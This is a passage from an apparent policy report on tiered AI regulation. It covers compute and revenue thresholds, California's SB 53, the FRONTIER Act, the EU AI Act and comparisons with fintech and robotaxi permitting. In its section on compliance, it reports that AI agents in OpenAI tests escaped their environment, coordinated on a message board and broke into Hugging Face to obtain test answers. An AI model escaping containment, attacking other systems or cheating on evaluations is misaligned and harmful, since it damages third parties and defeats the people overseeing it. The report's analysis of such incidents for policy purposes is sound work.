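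Jysmä and colleagues tested a fuller version of this model on a Finnish payroll tax that ended in 2009. Firms whose annual capital depreciation exceeded €50,500 paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms just below that threshold. The threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18 per cent, and the shortfall extended to firms more than eight times the threshold. It also lowered employment, capital and value added at affected firms by about 10 per cent.

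A conventional before-and-after comparison showed almost no effect because it counted firms that had held back because of the tax as unaffected by it. The model predicted the distribution that emerged after the reform using only earlier data. But it leaves out firms that open or close, and start-ups often fail.

If a threshold holds back slower-growing firms in this way, a fast-growing firm will face fewer medium-sized rivals, in addition to whatever it saves by complying late. None of the studies measures this combined advantage, and they cover banks and Finnish employers, which rarely grow as fast as an AI start-up.

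### What training compute and revenue leave out

Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance which duties will apply. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold then misses models that legislators wanted to cover.

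A training threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses when it runs. Many current models can work on a problem for a long time, try several answers and use other software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that requires 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it does much more computing for each question. Training compute would then understate the system's ability by a factor of a hundred. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening, and they do identify the models that are most expensive to train.

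Revenue gives some idea of whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. A laboratory may work for years before it sells anything, while a large retailer that trained one frontier model would immediately count as a large developer in California because of its retail sales. Revenue may also rise long after a dangerous capability appears, or fall because a competitor cuts its prices.

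Developers report their own revenue and training compute, just as French employers reported their own headcounts. Auditors usually check a large company's revenue, but there is no comparable routine check of training compute. If developers face little risk of punishment for reporting a wrong figure, the number just below a threshold may depend more on their record-keeping than on their models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* makes the case for simple thresholds in banking. A single number is objective and transparent and leaves little room for arbitrage, although it makes a firm's obligations jump at the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly calls AI thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

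### How the FRONTIER Act measures a developer

The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses several of these problems. It combines affiliates' finances and counts compute from later training. It also counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it, so a change of accounting method would not move a developer to another tier. It tests a developer's size on the first day of every month, while California does so once a year.

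Counting later training closes much of the gap between a model's first version and its later ones, but the computing used to run a model still does not count. A developer that adds an important new feature to a model already above 10^26 operations may have to publish a new report. A model that never reaches 10^26 remains outside the frontier definition, however capable it becomes with more computing time or better tools. The bill's list of development expenditures covers training, security and evaluation but does not mention the cost of running models for customers.

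The larger gap arises because the definition of the large tier requires a developer to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses the history of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to show that requiring both of two tests covers fewer models than requiring either one. A version from May 2024 covered models that passed a compute threshold or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as models that did. The final version covered only models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million.

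There is a reasonable argument for requiring companies to meet both tests. If either test were enough, an established company with $50 million of ordinary sales would enter the large tier as soon as it trained one frontier model. Requiring both limits the audit and registration duties to companies that have sales and spend heavily on AI. But it also makes the heavier safety duties depend on revenue, and a model used only inside a laboratory with no customers can still be dangerous.

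The U.S. House of Representatives text seems to reflect this elsewhere. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, neither of which requires a sale. It also requires the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But the department can only raise the thresholds, so it could not lower them to cover a dangerous developer.

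### The laboratory with almost no revenue

The bill's June draft left a gap for laboratories without sales revenue, which critics nicknamed the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Their example is Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in June 2024. The company said it would build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before it sold anything else. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion.

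The July text only partly closes the loophole. If Safe Superintelligence trained a frontier model, it would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a model report until it released the model to others. Because it has almost no revenue, it would also be exempt from the large tier's duties, which include regularly sending the government summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. Those summaries would be especially useful from a company that planned to keep its most capable models to itself.

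Suppose the bill has been in force for several years, and a laboratory that has spent $2 billion in the past 36 months launches its first product. If it sells more than $50 million of it in the first month, it becomes a large developer on the first day of the next month. It then has 90 days to publish a framework and retain an auditor. Even if the model were the most capable in the world, the public could be using it for about four months before those duties applied.

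This is a weakness in the bill, but it doesn't show that Safe Superintelligence was trying to avoid regulation. The company chose its business model two years before the FRONTIER Act existed, and said it wanted to protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. Having no customers also limits some risks, because a model that only the company can use is harder for criminals to misuse.

None of the threshold studies described here covers AI developers, so they cannot show whether any developer has changed its size or training to stay in a lighter tier. Such changes would also be hard to detect with the usual method, because economists need many firms to draw a reliable curve and only a handful of companies would be near the FRONTIER Act's highest thresholds. A training run might also end just below 10^26 operations because of a limited budget, a shortage of chips or a more efficient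 algorithm.

Deliberately staying small would also be an expensive way to save on compliance. A developer that turned away customers to stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold would lose sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. Stopping a training run early might cost less, but the developer could end up with a worse model than its competitors. Planning documents or testimony would be better evidence of motive than the size of a company or training run, just as Zhao's messages were better evidence of why Binance acted as it did than its user numbers were.

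## Does the same pattern appear among AI companies?

Self-driving car companies have the longest record of any AI developers under graduated licences. California has licensed them in stages since 2014, and they need permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides there. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had tiered duties only since August 2025 in Europe and January 2026 in California, so there is much less evidence about them.

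### From test driver to paid driverless ride

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which autonomous cars may use public roads. Its rules for testing with a driver behind the wheel took effect in September 2014. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reported that from April 2018 the DMV could also issue permits for driverless testing and for deployment, meaning public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses companies that carry passengers. A company can charge fares under a CPUC deployment permit but not under a pilot permit, whether or not the pilot uses a safety driver. Each CPUC permit builds on a DMV permit, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

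By December 2019, 65 companies could test with a driver, but only Waymo could test without one, according to Streetsblog California (2019).

On 28 April 2026 the DMV approved rules that set a minimum distance for each step (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A developer of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe (Sierra Daily News). Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days, so the distance alone would not delay a well-funded company for long.

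CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* calls the state's permitting process tiered, but the process resembles the staged entry that Huertas proposes for finance more than it resembles the American AI tiers, because most of the scrutiny comes before a company can grow. Crash reporting used to be an exception, because under the rules SFMTA described a few years ago, companies had to report every crash to the DMV during testing but not during commercial deployment.

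### Uber and Tesla work around the permits

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with a safety driver, without the California DMV's $150 test permit. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a car that requires constant human supervision is not autonomous under the law. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed self-driving companies with few conditions. About three months later, Uber obtained the California permit.

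In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests. Investors still valued the self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in 2019. But in December 2020 Uber agreed to give the unit and $400 million to a competitor, Aurora, in exchange for shares.

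Uber's catch-up cost in California was tiny, so the deferral model would not have predicted that the company would risk a public fight to avoid a $150 permit. The permit also required Uber to report crashes and every time the driver had to take over, and that requirement may have mattered more to Uber than the fee.

Tesla has made much the same legal argument about the cars it sells, and the DMV has so far accepted it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can steer, brake and navigate, but the owner has to watch the road, so the DMV treats it as driver assistance. This let Tesla sell the software to the public while its rivals were still working through the permits. By the end of 2025 the software had about 1.1 million customers.

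The status matches how owners are supposed to use the cars better than it matches Tesla's advertising. In December 2025, after a judge found the company's marketing misleading, California's DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and the DMV dropped the threat in February 2026. Lawsuits over accidents have cost Tesla more than regulators' penalties have. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot.

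Tesla entered the taxi business through another lightly regulated category. In 2025 the CPUC gave it a charter permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, and it began carrying paying passengers around San Francisco with an employee in the driver's seat. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that Tesla was still not among the CPUC's autonomous permit holders in December 2026 and that it has served San José's airport under the charter permit since October 2025. An AI system wrote the article from public information, so it is a weak source on its own, but its account is consistent with the permit Tesla received in 2025.

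Tesla has thus won passengers in California without the driverless permits, but it still has to pay a driver for every car. In August 2026, Nevada approved paid driverless services in the county that includes Las Vegas. It capped first-year growth at 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and a third company, Aviari, according to Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The caps may simply reflect what each company asked for, but Tesla still received a limit five times as high as Waymo's after skipping California's driverless steps.

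### Cruise and Waymo take the permits in order

Cruise, a start-up that General Motors bought in 2016, quickly obtained each permit it needed. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in California, at first only at night and in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire department. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

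On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise disputed the DMV's account of what the company had disclosed, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

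Cruise's penalties from the CPUC, the federal road-safety regulator and the Justice Department came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, but Cruise had not resumed paid driverless rides since the suspension. Losing its permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The DMV acted within weeks, while the Financial Conduct Authority took years to fine Monzo and Starling.

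Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, went more slowly. It could test with a driver from September 2014 and without one from October 2018, but it could not charge for driverless rides until August 2023, nearly nine years after its first permit and 14 months after Cruise. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and investors valued it at $126 billion. In August 2026 the CPUC allowed it to expand further around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

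Three months later the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars had been driving through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Twelve years of graduated permits had not exposed the problem before the cars were carrying the public on freeways. But the DMV could stop the dangerous part of the service and leave the rest running, an option that Transport for London lacked when it refused Uber a licence.

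| Company | Route into California | Main setback | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Began without a test permit, then moved to Arizona | Killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Gave up its own self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Tesla | Driver-assistance status and a charter permit | Misleading-marketing case; $243 million jury verdict | Paid rides with a driver in California; approved for driverless rides in Nevada |
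| Cruise | Every permit, quickly | Lost its driverless permits in 2023 | Robotaxi business closed |
| Waymo | Every permit, slowly | Lost access to freeways in November 2026 | Paid driverless rides in several Californian cities |

Waymo is good evidence against the claim that growing first benefits companies. It waited for permission, even though Cruise started charging passengers sooner, and ended up with the business that both Uber and Cruise had wanted. After the DMV suspended Cruise, the permit requirements also protected Waymo, because any new competitor had to go through the same steps.

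Waymo could afford to wait because Alphabet paid for it. Most of the 65 permit holders of 2019 could not have counted on such funding. Waymo could also learn in Arizona, where regulation was lighter. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for one in California. A high valuation reflects expected profit, and Alphabet does not report Waymo's actual profit separately.

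Tesla, by contrast, used categories with lighter rules, sold its software to more than a million people and kept most of what it gained. Unlike Uber, it did not break California's permit rules, so its success suggests that the most profitable way to avoid needing a licence may be to sell a product that legally falls just outside the requirement.

### Have general-purpose developers complied so far?

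California's SB 53 relies on developers to write their own safety rules. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state took this approach because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are supposed to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California must still make basic choices about implementation, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

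New York and Illinois followed California's lead, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A breach of these laws is much harder to detect than a robotaxi operating without a permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before California's law took effect that it offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

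The first public allegation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against dangers such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. Failing to follow its published framework would have violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would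 neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

That dispute shows how little a developer may have to do to come into compliance with such a law. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and designed the test for whether it applied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low standard because a company may adopt any safety plan it likes and change it, as long as the company doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

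A much more serious incident followed in the summer, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models. AI agents running on the models escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that they were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires companies to report only a short list of incidents, such as injuries, which leaves out much of what happens during their own tests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the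 law.

In late September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and on 16 November the state sued. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, withheld information from investigators, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

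No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed their own incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Those disclosures give OpenAI's response some support, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings.

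If the state wins, OpenAI will have been penalized for growing too fast, but the penalty will have little to do with the tiers. The company has been above SB 53's revenue threshold since the law took effect, and the heavier tier did not require it to report its worst known accident.

### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, so Meta's refusal was not a breach, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

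The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine providers until August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that released a model in July 2025 got two more years to comply than one that released the same model a month later. This clearly rewards going first, but only until the developer replaces the old model, which most do well within two years.

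The reporting rules leave gaps in Europe too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits finished AI systems better than the models they are built on. Under the Commission's guidelines and the code, serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model also count, but neither document is binding.

Developers have found these duties cheap to meet because legislators largely copied what the companies were already doing. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. A developer that grew before 2026 therefore had to spend little to catch up, at least on paperwork. Security is more expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying after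 the Hugging Face attack that stronger protection during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". No California law had required that spending before the attack.

### Anthropic pays for pirated books

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the largest case so far of a general-purpose developer paying later for something it did while it was small. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries, and a group of authors later sued. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which means it needed no permission from the copyright holders. He ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

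The ruling gives unusually direct evidence of motive, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". By 2024 the company had switched to buying and scanning millions of printed books. This sequence closely matches the pattern of growing first and complying later, because the company took the shortcut while it was new and adopted the lawful method once it had money.

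In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model.

How heavy a penalty the $1.5 billion settlement was depends on the comparison. It was about seven times the $210 million that Anthropic would have spent buying all seven million copies at an assumed $30 each, and close to a third of the company's annual revenue at the time. But it was only 0.8 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued the company. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion when its shares began trading that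 month, and the settlement is less than 0.1 per cent of that.

Very little of Anthropic's value could have come from having those books a year or two early, so these percentages can't show that piracy was profitable. Anthropic settled before trial, where it could have faced a larger award. American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, or about $72 billion for the books in the settlement, which is more than Anthropic could have paid in 2025.

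Copyright is an imperfect parallel to licensing. Copyright law applied to Anthropic from its first day, whatever its size, so the company did not grow under a lighter tier. The copyright owners it wronged could sue together for a sum fixed by statute, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Money can also compensate an author fairly well for an unpaid copy, but it may not repair the harm that a safety licence exists to prevent.

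### How far does the comparison with fintech hold?

A bank that neglects its checks does more damage as it gains customers, so capping new accounts or deposits limits the harm. But AI models can be dangerous before they have any users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in a company's own tests, so a growth cap like the one BaFin imposed on N26 would not have prevented the attack. Fintech is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a firm can do in a lighter tier, though it may help estimate how much money the firm can save there.

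Regulators can also undo less of what some AI developers do. Nigeria's central bank could stop OPay from opening accounts within days, and California could take Waymo off the freeways because Waymo still controlled its cars. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, a government can likewise force it to withdraw the model, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. These developers cannot meet some duties late, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before outsiders have it. A duty that a firm can no longer perform adds nothing to its catch-up cost, so deferral looks cheapest in exactly the cases where the damage is permanent.

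An AI regulator could identify most developers of frontier models before they start training, because they have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars and obtain thousands of specialised chips, often months ahead. This would remove the excuse of late detection. Payment regulators lacked this advantage, since nobody could have told in 2015 which of hundreds of payment apps would become Revolut.

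This advantage is shrinking as cheaper methods spread. The Center for Data Innovation points out that developers can derive a smaller model from a larger one at a fraction of the cost and keep much of its ability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects strict compute thresholds to encourage creative accounting, and gives the example of American bank customers who split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 limit at which banks must report them. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal what the models are doing. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

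The biggest difference is who would benefit. Nubank and Revolut were newcomers that used lighter rules to take customers from established banks. In AI, the leading developers would enter the heaviest tier on the day a law took effect, because they grew before the rules existed. The incentive to grow first and comply later now applies mainly to their challengers, and some legislators would see that as the purpose of tiers.

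In 2025 OpenAI opposed SB 53 and argued that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs that large firms can. In August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and improve their security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties might be necessary but could also become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had other reasons to want stricter rules, because its models had attacked another company a month earlier. The new duties would also give OpenAI little protection if they applied only above $500 million of revenue, because most challengers would be exempt, whereas a single standard for everyone would protect it much more.

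Some challengers reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 it had released Grok 3, a model that outside researchers estimate took more than 10^26 operations to train. xAI's own sales in 2024 were far below $500 million. SB 53 was not yet law, but it would probably have counted xAI as large because the law includes affiliates' revenue and Musk also controlled the social network X. An independent start-up with the same model and sales would have stayed in the base tier for at least another year.

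## What rules would make growing first pay less, and at what cost?

In the deferral model, a legislature can shorten a start-up's stay in the base tier by bringing the catch-up date forward, reducing the duties the firm may put off, limiting its growth in the meantime, or increasing the penalties for breaking the law. Each of these would also burden small developers that would have behaved well anyway.

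### Notice before the threshold

The EU's two-week notification duty makes a provider report its model before the model enters the heavier tier, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains when a provider should know that its model will pass the threshold. Large training runs require a lot of planning, so the provider should estimate the compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider should keep checking whether the model will pass it, because the Commission counts the provider's later work on the model as part of the same model.

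The notice contains only an estimate to two significant figures and the method behind it. A provider can argue that its model is harmless, but doing so doesn't delay its duties, which continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

Early notice takes developers little effort, but it gives officials little information about danger. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, point out that no trained model exists to assess at that stage. They suggest that developers file a first notice three to four weeks before training, when they have settled how much computing to use. A fuller notice would follow after training, and another when the model is final. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) adds that companies could report the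 expected dates of the training run and describe the training data, including any biological sequences.

A developer might understate its compute estimate. Erben and colleagues would require two calculations, one from the hardware and one from the model's size, and would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

Legislators can apply the same idea to spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, includes sample wording that covers any developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act counts only spending from the past 36 months, which favours firms whose spending is rising quickly. Plans are harder to audit than past spending, but chip orders and investor presentations leave a record.

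### Smaller steps between tiers

In the earlier example of a notch, a heavier tier cost $12 million a year, so a firm with a 20 per cent profit margin needed another $60 million of revenue to break even after crossing. If the legislature splits that tier into four steps of $3 million, a firm needs only $15 million of extra revenue to recover the cost of each step. Recovering the cost of all four still takes $60 million, but a firm just over a threshold loses at most $3 million, so it has much less reason to stop growing.

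A regulator can easily scale some duties to a developer's size, such as registration fees, insurance and the frequency of audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier already decides how often to report on a very large developer based on its risks, but must report at least every six months. A security programme is harder to scale, because half-protected model weights are not much safer than unprotected ones.

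The Centre for Future Generations proposes a third tier for the EU, above a higher compute threshold, with duties to limit dangerous capabilities during training. This would add another increase in obligations at the higher threshold without reducing the existing increase at 10^25 FLOP.

Splitting one threshold into smaller steps mainly helps slow-growing firms. A developer that doubles every year passes each step in weeks, so it gains almost as much from waiting as before unless some steps come earlier than the old threshold did. More steps also require more measurements and legal advice. When American regulators replaced a single bank threshold with several, banks clustered below the new ones.

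### Spending or revenue

If meeting either the revenue test or the spending test in the July FRONTIER text were enough to classify a developer as large, a laboratory that had spent $2 billion and sold nothing would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. This would remove the reward for postponing sales and impose these duties earlier, while the laboratory is building its most capable models.

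The laboratory would have to pay for compliance out of investors' money. At the hypothetical $12 million a year, compliance would cost 3.6 per cent of the $333 million a year that a steady developer spends when it just reaches the threshold. That is noticeable but unlikely to stop it.

Congress could spare established companies with little AI spending by dropping the revenue test and relying on spending alone. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding spending whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. If the FRONTIER Act excluded this spending, precautions would no longer move a developer closer to the heavier tier, but companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

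### A few duties for every developer

A developer can't perform some duties late, such as testing a model before release and protecting its weights from theft. These should be the last duties waived for developers in a lighter tier.

Under the FRONTIER Act's base tier, a developer must report critical incidents to the government and tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about any that threatens imminent death or serious injury. But only large developers have to assess their models for catastrophic risk or describe how they protect the weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) treats security, testing and monitoring after release as the core of a licence. Congress could require security and testing from every frontier developer without creating a licence.

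Suppose these basic duties cost $200,000 of the $1 million a month that the invented start-up would spend on the whole programme, and that the catch-up cost falls in proportion. Deferring the rest would then save it $10.7 million, compared with $13.4 million for deferring everything. Of a hundred such start-ups, the fifty that fail would together spend about $212 million in present value on the basic duties, compared with $1.1 billion if the whole programme applied from the first day. The basic duties' $2.4 million a year is small for a developer that can afford a frontier training run, but might not be for a company that only adapts other firms' models, which is a reason to tie the duties to the compute threshold.

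This remedy changes the financial incentive only slightly, but it means the public no longer depends on a small developer's goodwill for urgent precautions.

### Holding a developer in its tier

A stronger rule would stop a firm at the threshold until a regulator had approved its move to the next tier. Singapore does this with payment firms and California with self-driving cars. Huertas's staged entry for finance works similarly. BaFin imposed its cap on N26 as a punishment, but this rule would apply to every firm, including those that had done nothing wrong.

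A hold reduces *G*, the profit from faster growth, because the firm can't use its head start beyond the threshold. It also gives the firm a reason to prepare early. Suppose a developer's annual revenue rate is $500 million and doubling every year, and a hold keeps it at $500 million for six months. The developer loses about $49 million of sales during the wait and is then six months behind where it would have been.

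Legislators would have to choose what to restrict while a developer waits for a licence. Revenue and users are easy to count, but capping them wouldn't stop a model from escaping during testing. A cap on training compute would address that risk, but developers would then in effect need a licence to train. Blocking the next release is a middle option, because research could continue while the developer waited.

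The drawbacks depend heavily on the regulator's capacity. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all of them worked in teams of six and each team took two months per model, they could assess 36 models a year. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, or more than 55 new ones a year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover even more models.

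A queue would hurt challengers most, because the leading developers already have products to sell while they wait. Automatically approving applications when the regulator misses a deadline, as the SANDBOX Act would, could shorten the queue but let unexamined models through.

### Bonds and insurance

A firm that posts a bond sets money aside before it starts, so it can't escape a fine by running out of money. A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to carry $5 million of insurance, post a bond for that amount or prove that they can cover it themselves.

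If a bond covered the fine even after a failure, the break-even fine in the invented example would fall from $127.5 million to about $64 million. But few start-ups have $64 million to set aside. If tying up the money costs 10 percentage points a year more than it earns, the bond costs $6.4 million a year, and honest firms pay that too. A start-up could instead buy a guarantee from a bonding company, which would probably want collateral.

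Letting financially strong companies guarantee their own obligations is tempting but risky. Several of the largest American coal companies had guaranteed their own clean-up costs before they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

If insurance were compulsory, premiums could reflect each developer's precautions, so a careful small firm might pay less than a careless large one. But insurers have very little experience of serious AI accidents on which to base prices, and no policy would cover a catastrophe in full. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better for moderate harms, such as a break-in at another company, than for the mass-casualty events that frontier laws mainly address.

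### Penalties tied to gains

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For larger firms, the maximum fine depends on turnover, which is only loosely related to what a firm gained from a breach. A 3 per cent fine reaches the $127.5 million in the example only if turnover is at least $4.25 billion. With the $50 million growth benefit, the break-even fine was $604 million, which would require turnover above $20 billion.

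The FRONTIER Act's fines would instead grow with the length of a violation, as the developer's gains usually do. At $1 million a day for one continuing violation, they would pass $127.5 million after 128 days. A developer that defied an emergency order to suspend a model would face up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Fines would only reach these totals if prosecutors and courts were willing to count every day.

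A penalty could be based on the money a company made by breaking the law. If the company expects a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty has to be about 3.3 times that sum to remove the expected gain, and more if punishment is delayed. The gain is hard to measure, as the FCA's treatment of Monzo showed. A regulator could instead use all the revenue from a model during the breach, which a company can't easily hide, though this overstates the gain if the model would have sold well anyway.

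Multiplied penalties suit clear duties, such as registering or obtaining a permit, better than vague ones. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed about what the company's own framework required. A developer facing a ruinous fine over wording like that would promise less in its framework. None of these penalties affects a firm that grows lawfully in a lighter tier.

### Who should be able to move the thresholds?

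The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would allow officials to raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after they published it.

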